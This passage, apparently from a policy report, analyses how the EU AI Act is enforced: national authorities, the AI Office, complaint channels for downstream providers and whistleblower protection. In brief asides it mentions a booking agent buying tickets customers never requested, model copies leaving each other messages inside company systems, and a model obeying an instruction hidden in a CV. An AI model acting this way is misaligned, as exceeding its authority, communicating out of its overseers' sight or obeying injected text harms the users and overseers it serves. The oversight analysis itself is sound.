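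The close relationship also has advantages. Officials can ask a specialist about a confusing test result without hiring one, and the Panel's questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of the special meeting. A body with its own secretariat and investigators would have more freedom, but it would cost more and might duplicate the Office's work.

The arrangement is weakest when the Panel thinks the Office has missed or underestimated a risk, because the officials who made the original judgement may also decide whether to give the Panel documents and whether to close its alert. The Commission could make these decisions easier to check by telling the AI Board about every alert, including those it closes. It currently has to inform the Board only before acting on an alert, although its reports on document requests must also cover refusals.

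### Whether 31 votes are too many

The regulation cites the "possible implications" of an alert for a provider as the reason for requiring a majority. An alert can lead to an investigation, and news of one could damage a company even if officials found nothing wrong. The requirement also prevents a few members with unusual views from taking up the Office's limited time. An alert backed by 31 experts would be harder for the Office to dismiss.

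But most members will not be specialists in the risk concerned. If the Panel's members were spread evenly across the eight areas in the call, each area would have seven or eight people. Even if all the specialists in one area agreed, they would need more than 20 votes from colleagues who know less about the subject. Those colleagues might reasonably hesitate, especially when some of the evidence, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, is too dangerous to share widely.

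The Panel can reduce the delay without a change to the regulation, because it may adopt more specific procedures for alerts. It could set a voting deadline of a few days for urgent cases and ask a small group of specialists to review the evidence first. The secretariat would have to agree to these rules, and an alert would still need 31 votes.

Members can also warn the AI Office informally. In an emergency, a telephone call may be faster, because the Commission can begin an investigation without an alert. But an informal warning doesn't oblige the Office to decide anything within two weeks, and if the Office ignored it, the member would still have to persuade 30 colleagues to support an alert.

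## National authorities

National authorities do not supervise the model company in the recruitment example, but a national authority may be the first public body to notice a fault in the model, because it can examine how the tool treats real applicants. It also has more legal powers than a Scientific Panel member testing the model from outside. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties.

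Those powers apply to AI systems. If the evidence leads to the underlying model, the authority needs help from the AI Office or the Commission.

### When the fault seems to lie in the model

Suppose that in March 2028, three months after the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment tools, a national authority tests one such tool with 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. The tool shortlists 40% of applicants with names typical of the majority population, but only 28% of those with names typical of a minority. With this many CVs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

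The software firm must give the authority full access to its documentation and the data it used to develop the tool. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and the other evidence is not enough. Suppose the inspectors find nothing in the firm's code or hiring data to explain the gap. They then buy ordinary access to the underlying model, use it to rank the same CVs without the firm's instructions, and get a similar result.

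This points to the model but does not explain the cause. The model company may have tested for this kind of bias and missed it, or never tested for it. The software firm doesn't know which, because it has only the information that model companies must give downstream providers.

A national authority can ask the model company directly, but it can't fine the company for refusing, because only the Commission can enforce the company's duty to cooperate.

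### Getting information through the AI Office

Article 75(3), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lets a national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

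The article states that access "shall be enforced", so the Office can't ignore a valid request. But it can supply less than the authority wants, because it decides what is relevant. For example, it might hand over the results of the company's bias tests but withhold the list of training data sources. It might also conclude that the authority has not tried hard enough to get the information on its own. The article doesn't require the Office to give reasons in either case.

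Thirty days is also short if the Office has not yet asked the company for its documentation. If officials took a week to prepare an information request and gave the company three weeks to answer, they would have two days left to check the reply and forward it.

For an open-source model without systemic risk, there might be no file for the Office to obtain, although the authority could download the model and test it. Article 75(3) also covers only high-risk systems, so an authority could not use it to investigate an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

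### Asking the Commission to investigate the model

Under Article 88(2), a national authority may ask the Commission to use its own powers over a model if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its job. This could achieve more than a request for documents, because the AI Office could evaluate the model to check whether the bias also appears in other languages and occupations. The Commission may decline, and the article does not require it to give reasons or answer by a deadline.

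Even if an evaluation confirmed the bias, the model company might not have broken the law. None of the four basic duties of model providers requires a model to treat all groups equally. The company would be in breach if it had omitted required information about its testing from its documents. The extra duties for systemic-risk models cover threats to fundamental rights only where they amount to a systemic risk at EU level. The software firm is responsible for its tool even if the fault comes from someone else's model.

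The authority can also ask for support from the Scientific Panel, and the AI Office decides on the request within two weeks. An expert could help design a test that separates the model's influence from the influence of the firm's instructions.

### What the authority can do alone

The authority doesn't have to wait for these answers. Under Article 79, if it finds that the tool breaks the rules, it must order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That deadline can pass before the AI Office's 30 days are up, so the firm may have to act before anyone knows the cause. It could switch to another model, suspend sales, or remove names from CVs before the model processes them. Removing names might not be enough, because a model can still infer an applicant's background from schools or languages.

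If the firm does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the tool on its national market and inform the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. If it agrees with the authority, every member state must restrict the tool.

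Under Article 82, the authority can also order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. It can therefore protect applicants in its own country without proving what went wrong inside the model.

These measures do not change the model, though. If eleven other firms had built recruitment tools on it, authorities would have to deal with each firm separately. They could propose a joint investigation with the Commission if the tools posed a serious risk in at least two countries, but the company that developed the model would still be outside their control.

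| What the authority can use | When it applies | Time limit | Who can refuse or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the model, Article 75(3) | It cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it | 30 days | The AI Office decides what is relevant |
| Request to use the Commission's powers over the model, Article 88(2) | Necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work | None | The Commission, without having to give reasons |
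| Scientific Panel support | The authority needs technical advice | Two weeks for the decision | The AI Office |
| Orders and national bans, Article 79 | An AI system breaks the rules | At most 15 working days for the firm to comply | The Commission can later find a national ban unjustified |

### How the 2026 amendments moved the boundary

The authority has fewer options if the model company makes the recruitment tool itself. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also developed the model. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, makes the Office "exclusively competent" for them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the change, with 174 abstentions.

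The new Article 75 also applies when the model's provider and the system's provider belong to the same *undertaking*, an EU law term for a single economic unit, even if it consists of several companies. A model company therefore can't return to national supervision by having a subsidiary sell the system.

The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. ChatGPT is covered on both grounds, because OpenAI makes both the system and its model, and the Commission has designated the service as a very large online search engine, as Uuk reports. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface recommends that the AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services Act team connect their risk assessments, since both now supervise ChatGPT.

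National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company makes both the model and the system. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, mentions products with their own EU safety rules, tools for courts, and systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The adopted text adds critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. These exceptions apply to the rule on companies that make both model and system, but the text has none for the rule on platforms and search engines.

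| Example | Who supervises the system's provider |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool that an independent firm builds on another company's model | National authority |
| Recruitment tool from the model company or its subsidiary | AI Office |
| Safety system for a power grid from the model company | National authority |
| Medical device with software from the model company, under EU product rules | National authority |
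| Chatbot inside a very large online platform, built on another company's model | AI Office |

The AI Office also gained stronger powers over these systems than it has over models. It can inspect company premises, order a company to preserve documents, and impose daily penalties until the company complies. It can also recover the cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules, which may help an office with few staff.

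Inspections of AI systems could also help with supervising models. The amended Act allows the information collected to be used only for the purposes of the Act, which cover the duties of model providers. If officials inspected a company because of its chatbot and found records showing that it had skipped tests on the underlying model, they could probably use those records in a case about the model. But the inspection would have to be about the chatbot, and the company could challenge one that was really a search for evidence about the model.

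### Less duplicated work, but slower local action

Suppose a company that makes a general-purpose AI model also sells its own recruitment tool in all 27 member states. If every national authority spent 40 days examining the tool, the total would be 1,080 working days, about what five officials work in a year. The AI Office could examine it much more thoroughly in 120 days and still save most of that time. It could also examine the model and the tool together, since the same company holds the evidence about both.

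The change would save less work than 27 complete investigations, which were never likely because national authorities already have to inform each other about problems that cross borders. It still prevents several authorities from starting separate cases or reaching different conclusions about the same tool.

The disadvantage is that the authority closest to the harm can't take the tool off its own market. If it has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. If an independent software firm had made the tool, the authority could have ordered a correction within 15 working days. The Office can answer before the deadline, but a discriminatory tool could reject thousands of applicants before the Office decides to investigate.

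Local authorities may also learn less about serious incidents in their own country. Providers of high-risk systems normally report these to the authorities of the country where they happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the tool discriminated against applicants in Portugal and the company's representative was in Ireland, the Irish authority would receive the information, but the article does not require anyone to tell the Portuguese one.

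National authorities keep some access. The Portuguese authority still supervises the employer and can find out how it used the tool. The AI Office may ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it or, with their agreement, borrow their investigators. It must notify a country's authority before removing a system from that country's market. National authorities can therefore discover a problem, but they depend on the Office to deal with the company that caused it.

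### Which countries have appointed authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that can make such a request, but some still had none a year later. A month after the deadline, only seven had notified the Commission of a regulator, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In March 2026, Marcelin counted eight countries on the Commission's list of *single points of contact*, the authorities through which a country deals with the public, the Commission and other member states. An undated copy of that list also has eight names, three of them awaiting a final national decision.

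The Future of Life Institute produced a more detailed count on 17 June 2026:

- 9 countries had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a *notifying authority*, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems;
- 12 had appointed one of them, announced a choice or proposed a law;
- 6 had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That brings the total to at least ten, and it may be higher because Poland's lower house passed a law in June.

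Denmark shows how much the counts depend on definitions. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not yet appointed any national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The 2025 law may cover only some of the Act's rules.

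*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more optimistic picture. Its larger database lists 72 bodies with a role under the Act in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Some of the authorities it lists do not yet appear on the Commission's lists. The database also classifies Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a central authority, although the Future of Life Institute had found in June that none of them had formally appointed one. It is therefore a better guide to how countries plan to organise supervision than to how many are ready to do it.

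Comparable figures on national authorities' budgets and staff do not seem to be public. When enforcement began, the European Commission noted that enforcement would depend on these authorities being "adequately resourced". The Commission can take legal action against countries that have not designated any authority. But an authority with a legal mandate and two employees would count as designated, even though it could hardly run a test with 1,000 pairs of CVs.

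Every member state has named the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. If the documents about a high-risk tool are not enough to determine whether it discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test, but only in countries that have such an authority.

### Three ways to organise supervision

Ireland divides the work among existing regulators. Euronews (2025) reported that the country had designated some 15 authorities, and the government planned to add a National AI Office to coordinate them. Spain created a specialised agency for AI in 2023, although other regulators also take part. Germany gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also collects complaints about breaches of the Act.

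Germany's choice is common. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that nine countries had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. These regulators already have engineers and experience with large technology companies, but they know less about how employers hire. Under the Irish approach, sector regulators can more easily recognise unfair treatment in their own sectors. But each has to learn how AI systems work, and they all need to recognise when problems in different sectors come from the same model.

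A single authority may see only one unusual case. If a recruitment tool, a tutoring service and an insurance assistant built on the same model all treat the same minority worse, three Irish regulators might each investigate a different firm. Unless they compared results, none would have a strong reason to ask the Commission to look at the model. Countries can share such experience at the AI Board, where they discussed market surveillance on 18 November, according to Uuk. The Board only advises and coordinates.

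### Central or national enforcement

The best reason for supervising model providers centrally is that specialists are scarce. The AI Office already finds it hard to recruit enough of them, and 27 national authorities with the same task would compete for them. The model and its test records are also the same whichever country investigates.

Central enforcement also prevents companies from choosing the most lenient authority. If each country supervised the model providers based there, a government that wanted to attract AI companies would have a reason to enforce the rules leniently. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that differences in enforcement are now a bigger challenge to the EU's single market than differences in the rules.

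The General Data Protection Regulation provides some evidence of how enforcement by national authorities works. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead. For many large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. In its case against WhatsApp, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, their joint board intervened, and the final fine was €225 million, issued in 2021 after an investigation of almost three years.

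Supporters of central enforcement can point to the low fine first proposed and the delay. But the case also shows the value of involving other authorities, who could object and force a higher fine. National authorities have no vote on the Commission's decisions about model providers. If the Commission proposed a very low fine or never opened a case, they could complain but could not change the outcome.

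If the Commission doesn't enforce the rules, no national authority can do so in its place. The Commission might hold back for political or economic reasons as well as technical ones. Uuk summarises a New York Times report from September 2026 that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical drawbacks. Under national enforcement, an authority in one country could also yield to political pressure, but another might still act.

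Dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities can also delay action when nobody knows where a fault lies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents complicate this division. For example, a travel company might build a booking agent on another company's model, and the agent might start buying tickets that customers did not request. The cause could be the model, the travel company's instructions or the way the two interact. The national authority can investigate the travel company at once, but it may need the AI Office to determine whether the model is at fault.

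Central enforcement is easier to justify for models than for the products companies build on them. A biased recruitment tool harms applicants in particular places, and a local authority can test it without understanding everything about the model. The 2026 amendments could have left those authorities the power to suspend such a tool temporarily while the AI Office investigated. That would have brought back some risk of conflicting decisions, but applicants would not have had to wait up to four months to learn whether anyone would investigate the tool.

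## Downstream providers, deployers and members of the public

As a downstream provider, the software firm in the recruitment example has its own right to complain about model companies to the AI Office, without going through a national authority. It reads its supplier's documentation and uses the model every day, so it may notice some problems before any official does. The employer and the job applicants have weaker rights, and it is unsettled whether they can formally complain about a model.

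### The right to complain

Article 89(2) of the AI Act allows downstream providers to complain that a model provider has broken the law. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give reasons and include at least:

- the model provider's point of contact;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned, and why the complainant believes the provider infringed them;
- any other information the complainant considers relevant, including evidence it gathered itself.

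The AI Office opened a channel for these complaints when enforcement began. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a firm completes and signs a form in any official EU language and emails it to the Office. The firm must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give its name and contact details. The channel covers all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a firm may complain about safety testing or cybersecurity as well as the documents it receives.

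The AI Act's definition of a downstream provider includes companies that build on their own models, and Article 89(2) does not require the complainant to be a customer of the company it accuses. On that wording, a model company with its own chatbot could complain about a rival. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the complaints channel more narrowly, as one for firms whose system contains another provider's model. That would exclude many direct rivals, but the web page cannot override the Act.

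The wording also helps firms that have changed supplier. If the recruitment firm moves to another model, it is still a downstream provider, so it can report its old supplier without risking its current service.

### Whether the AI Office must act or answer

Article 89 does not oblige the AI Office to investigate a complaint or set a deadline for a reply. The Office gives each complaint a reference number and promises to examine the information. It also promises to tell the complaining firm if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit, but does not promise to tell the firm what it decides on an eligible complaint.

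Anyone who writes to an EU institution has a right under EU law to an answer, but a short acknowledgement might satisfy it. A firm that hears nothing more could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot order the Commission to open a case.

Other EU laws are clearer about whether authorities must respond to complaints. In competition cases, the Commission aims to tell complainants within four months what it plans to do. To reject a complaint that the complainant still pursues, it must adopt a decision, which the complainant can challenge in court. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, expressly states that authorities have no obligation to follow up on information from third parties. The AI Act contains neither this exemption nor a duty to adopt a decision when rejecting a complaint.

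A complainant has only one firm right, which comes from the European Commission's implementing regulation. The complainant may comment before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint, but it has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings. If the model company updated its documentation during the case, for example, the recruitment firm could point out that the new version still omits the information it needs. It would have to comment without seeing the Commission's file, which only the accused company has a right to inspect.

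### What a downstream provider can observe

Missing or outdated documentation is the easiest breach for these firms to notice. Teichmann writes that they depend heavily on the quality and completeness of what the model company gives them. A firm can check the documents against the Act's list of required contents and, if it buys from two model companies, compare the two sets. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice's transparency chapter must normally answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days, so a firm can use dated emails to prove a missed deadline.

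A firm can also detect unexplained changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose the recruitment firm runs the same 500 CVs through the model every week, and about ten shortlisting decisions normally change because the model's answers vary slightly. If 61 change one week, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model company may have released a new version, added a filter or changed how it runs the model. The firm cannot tell which, but it can check whether the documentation mentions a change. Its dated results could also help officials later, when the old version may no longer be available.

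The firm's own tests may reveal a weakness that the documentation should have mentioned, such as the model obeying an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV. This does not show that the model company skipped a test, since it may have tested for such attacks and missed this one.

Customers can rarely detect other breaches, because they receive only a general description of the training data and cannot inspect the model company's security or unpublished evaluations. A firm could still complain about such a breach, but would usually have to rely on news reports or a tip from an employee.

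### A model complaint

A complaint about documentation can be short. The recruitment firm might write:

> **Complaint under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, 15 March 2027**
>
> The complainant sells a recruitment tool that ranks CVs. It is a downstream provider because the tool uses Model M, which another company has offered in the EU since September 2026. Annex 1 gives the model provider's point of contact. On 12 January 2027 the provider replaced version 2 of the model with version 3. In the complainant's weekly test on the same 500 CVs, 61 shortlisting decisions then changed, compared with about ten in a normal week. The provider's documentation still describes version 2. It does not give the type and origin of the data used to train version 3, or any known limitations in comparing qualifications. The complainant does not know whether the provider tested version 3 on comparing qualifications.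 It asked for the missing information on 18 January and 8 February, and on 10 February the provider replied with a link to a product announcement. The complainant considers that the provider has infringed Article 53(1)(b), which requires it to keep this information up to date and make it available. Without the information, the complainant cannot judge the model's limitations or prepare for the duties that will apply to its tool from 2 December 2027. It asks the Commission to obtain the current documentation and to request that the provider supply the missing information. Annexes 2 to 4 contain the documentation, the correspondence and the test results. Annex 4 contains business secrets, so a redacted version is also attached.

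An official could check the main allegation by asking the model company for the documentation it gives customers and comparing that documentation with the date of the update. The complaint also separates what the firm knows from what it suspects.

The redacted annex protects the firm's secrets. The Commission may ask a complainant to identify the confidential parts of its documents. If the complainant does not, the Commission may treat the documents as containing nothing confidential.

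### Why firms may stay silent

A firm that complains may damage its relationship with a supplier it needs. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but this does not guarantee secrecy from the accused company. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, according to the complaint channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can obtain access to the file to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation, firms that volunteer documents agree that the accused company may see them.

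The accused company sees the file only after it receives the preliminary findings, and it may use the documents only in that case and related proceedings, not to punish a customer. But it could work out who complained much earlier from a detailed question by officials, then find another reason to end the contract.

Contracts can add to the risk, because a small firm usually has to accept a model company's standard terms. These may restrict how the firm tests the model or let the company end the service at short notice. A court might refuse to let such terms block a complaint to a regulator, but few small firms would want to pay for a test case.

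The recruitment firm should have a stronger negotiating position from December 2027. Article 25(4) will then require providers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their components to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allow fines for breaching this duty. The firm could then use the duty to demand information before it considers a complaint.

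Switching to another model is possible but expensive. The recruitment firm would have to rewrite its instructions to the model and repeat its tests, and a substantial change to a high-risk tool can require a new conformity assessment. Economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes leaving and complaining as the two main responses of dissatisfied customers. Many customers who can leave easily do so without saying what was wrong, while those who can't have more reason to complain but also more to lose. The most likely complainants are therefore firms that have already left, firms with several suppliers, and customers too large for the model company to lose.

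Even without retaliation, a firm may prefer to let another firm complain. Suppose 500 firms use a model, and its poor documentation costs each of them €5,000 a year in extra testing. A complaint costs €30,000 to prepare and has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit over one year is €2,500 per firm and €1.25 million in total, but no single firm gains enough to pay for the complaint. If complaining also carries a 5% risk of losing the supplier, and switching costs €400,000, the expected cost rises by €20,000.

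If 100 of the firms shared the preparation, each would pay only €300. The model company would also find it much harder to punish 100 customers than one.

Competitors have the opposite incentive. If the model company launched its own recruitment tool, the software firm might complain partly to slow down its new rival. The evidence could still be true, but officials would need to check whether the firm had left out facts that favoured the model company. Complainants may also drop a case for commercial reasons. In 2016 Google and Microsoft agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other. A downstream provider could drop its complaint in return for a discount, although the AI Office could continue the investigation on its own initiative.

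### Experience with complaints under other laws

Complaints have led to some of the EU's largest cases against technology companies:

| Complaint | Time until the fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Price-comparison site Foundem, 2009, about how Google ranked rival shopping services | More than seven years | €2.4 billion |
| Spotify, 2019, about Apple's App Store rules | Five years | €1.8 billion |
| Privacy groups noyb and La Quadrature du Net, 2018, about Google's privacy information and consent | Eight months | €50 million |

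Spotify is the closest parallel to a downstream provider, because it depended on Apple to reach iPhone users and also competed with Apple's music service. It was willing to complain publicly, but it was a large, well-known company that Apple could not easily remove from its App Store, and a small recruitment firm has much less protection against being cut off.

The French data protection authority handled the privacy complaint. It could inspect the disputed notices and settings itself, which probably helped it decide quickly. Complaints about missing model documentation should have the same advantage. Investigating a complaint about shortened safety tests would require internal records and could take much longer.

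These successes are not typical. In 2025 noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. Many cases concern a single person's data, and a company may correct the problem without a penalty, so not all of the other 98.7% were failures. Still, a firm's complaint probably won't lead to a fine.

No complaint from a downstream provider under the AI Act seems to have become public by early December 2026. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the cases the Commission is preparing against the two companies arose from the summer's hacking incidents. The Office treats complaints confidentially, so the lack of public complaints does not prove that firms are afraid to use the channel.

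### What employers and applicants can do

An employer that uses an AI recruitment tool can see the tool's results for thousands of applicants, while each applicant usually sees only their own. But the employer has a reason not to report discrimination, because doing so could expose it to claims from people it rejected.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the "relevant market surveillance authority". activeMind.legal's *Article 85* requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work, but does not require it to investigate each one or reply by a set date.

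If the model company makes the tool itself, the complaint goes to the AI Office through its general Complaint Tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says any person or organisation with grounds for a complaint may use it. The complainant must give their name, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. The Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. It may also use its powers over AI systems in response to a complaint, even before formally starting an investigation.

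The Complaint Tool does not accept reports of breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the separate Whistleblower Tool, for people who work with a provider, does. A job applicant could use the Complaint Tool to report discrimination by a model company's recruitment tool, but not the company's failure to document the underlying model.

It is less clear whether someone can complain to a national authority about a model provider. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes two readings of Article 85. On the broader reading, they can, because the article covers infringements of the Act in general and does not mention AI systems. The "relevant" authority could be the one in the complainant's country. That authority could not investigate the model, but it could ask the Commission to do so.

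On the narrower reading, the relevant authority is the one that supervises the AI system concerned, so a complaint must be about a system. The Act's structure gives this reading some support. Only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties, and Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a special right to complain about breaches. That right would be less necessary if anyone could already complain under Article 85. Supporters of the broader reading can reply that Article 89(2) would still be useful because it lets downstream providers complain directly to the Commission.

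The difference matters most when a complaint concerns only a model. Suppose a novelist believes that a company's public training summary leaves out a large collection of pirated books. No faulty AI system is involved, so on the narrower reading the novelist has no formal route under Article 85. Even on the broader reading, the national authority might be unable to help, because it can ask the Commission to act only when its own work requires it. In the recruitment case, the authority is already responsible for the tool, so it has a much better reason to ask.

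The narrower reading fits the Act's division of responsibilities better, but no court has settled the question, and the Commission's instructions for its own form do not bind national authorities. The novelist can still write to the AI Office, which may use any credible information to start its own inquiry. Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter must also let rights holders complain to them directly.

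Consumer organisations may also be able to go to court. Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce there on behalf of groups of consumers. An organisation would still have to show that a breach harmed, or could harm, consumers' collective interests, which would be difficult if the only problem were a missing document.

### Making complaints easier and safer

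The EU's 2019 directive on unfair trading practices in the food supply chain is meant to protect small suppliers who complain about powerful buyers. It bans buyers from retaliating, lets producer organisations complain for their members, and requires authorities to protect a complainant's identity on request and give reasons if they do not act. The same measures could help downstream providers, although in their case the more powerful company is usually the seller.

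A ban on retaliation would discourage a model company from openly cutting off a customer that complains about it, but the company's motives could be hard to prove. If the customer's price rises six months after the complaint, for example, the company may have raised prices for everyone. Lawmakers could require the company to justify ending a customer's access during the year after a complaint. But a customer that expected to lose access for misusing the model could then file a complaint to protect itself, so the rule would need an exception for urgent safety or security reasons.

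A smaller change would be to ban contract terms that prevent customers from approaching a regulator. The Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from stopping their business users in this way. Such a ban would not prevent subtler retaliation, such as slower technical support.

Trade bodies could share the cost of complaints and make individual members harder to identify. Article 89(2) gives the right to complain to downstream providers, so an association that does not provide an AI system would currently need a member to sign the complaint. But some trade bodies also represent model companies, which may pay much of their budget. An association of smaller firms would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would still need detailed test records from its members to support a complaint.

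The Commission could add fields to its standard complaint form for the model version, test dates, and any requests the complaining firm sent to the provider. Officials could then group complaints about the same model and spot patterns that no single customer could see. An easier form might also attract more unfounded complaints, especially since a language model can write a plausible one in seconds, and each would take time to check. Requiring at least one dated document or test result would limit this without excluding many serious complaints.

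A duty to reply would make it harder for the Office to ignore a good complaint. National authorities already have a right to an answer within four months, with reasons for any refusal, and lawmakers could extend that right to downstream providers. The objection is that the Office has few people to spare. If it received 200 complaints a year and each took two days to answer, replies would occupy almost two officials full-time. But if those complaints concerned only 20 different problems, officials could write one explanation for each problem and send it to everyone affected. Writing the replies would then take about 40 days.

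## Whistleblowers, researchers and campaign groups

Employees of a model company can report breaches that leave no trace outside it, such as a safety test that was cut short. Researchers and campaign groups lack inside access, but they can compare what a company publishes with what the law requires.

### Legal protection for employees

Suppose the provider that cut its cyberattack tests short had planned 50 test runs, stopped after 12, and described all 50 as complete in its model report. An engineer has the log and wants to send it to the AI Office.

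Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, protects the engineer. It applies to reports of infringements of the AI Act (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). This protection began on 2 August 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Before then, the Directive protected people who reported problems with AI only if the problem also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

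A guide on the EU AI Act website describes the Directive's protections. An employer may not dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise punish someone for making a report. If it takes action against a whistleblower, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. A worker who wins such a case can get the job back with full back pay. The Directive also protects contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's actions.

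The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and points to a breach. This is important in a large company, where someone may see that a test stopped early without knowing whether another team finished it.

The engineer may use the company's internal channel, go to an authority, or do both at once. Going to the press is riskier. The Directive protects people who go public mainly if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action within about three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Member states have written this part into national law in different ways.

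### How the Whistleblower Tool works

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel, the Whistleblower Tool, in November 2025. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports employees of AI companies, called it the first of its kind in the world. AIWI is not neutral, because it advised the Office on the channel.

The engineer can upload the log without giving a name. The tool then provides a secure inbox, through which officials can ask questions and the engineer can answer them anonymously. According to Pingen, the Office promises to:

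- confirm receipt within seven working days;
- say within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers;
- report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

AIWI says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

The inbox may be more useful than the first report, because the AI Office has no power to search the company's premises and so has to know which documents to ask for. The engineer could use it to tell officials what the log is called, which system holds it and who approved the early stop. The Commission could then request that log by name, which would make it much harder for the company to send an incomplete answer.

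A precise request can also expose the source. If only eight people had access to the log, the company would have eight suspects as soon as the request arrived. Officials could instead ask for the logs of every safety test from the past year, which would hide the engineer better but give the Office far more to read.

### Gaps in the protection

Many of the people who know most about advanced models work in California. They may use the tool, but the Directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their employment contract. An engineer in Dublin would have full protection but might never have seen the log. A colleague in San Francisco with a Californian contract would have to rely on the Office's confidentiality and on American law. AIWI notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, may protect such a person if the company has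 misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

Confidentiality agreements are a smaller obstacle in the EU than many employees probably assume. Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive prevents employers from using a contract to remove a whistleblower's rights. Under Article 21, people do not breach a duty of secrecy if they reasonably believed they had to disclose the information to reveal an infringement. The same test limits what they may take, so an engineer could justify sending a test log, but hardly the model's weights.

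Such agreements can still frighten people into silence, especially outside the EU. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

Another gap is that the tool accepts reports about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, but the Directive protects only people who report suspected breaches of EU law, including attempts to get around it. If an OpenAI engineer had noticed early on that copies of a model were leaving each other messages inside the company's systems, they might not have been protected for reporting it. It is disputed whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, and according to the guide, it is unclear whether people who report risks from purely internal use are protected.

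While the law remains unsettled, the engineer could reasonably believe that the Act applied, and that belief should be enough. If the courts later ruled that the Act did not cover internal models, the next engineer could no longer rely on that belief. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger anonymously inside the company, even without a violation, according to the California Legislature.

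Protection also varies within the EU. Every member state has implemented the Directive in law, but the Commission reported in 2024 that several of these laws fell short, including on retaliation. The guide adds that some countries may be slow to extend their laws to the AI Act.

### What past cases show

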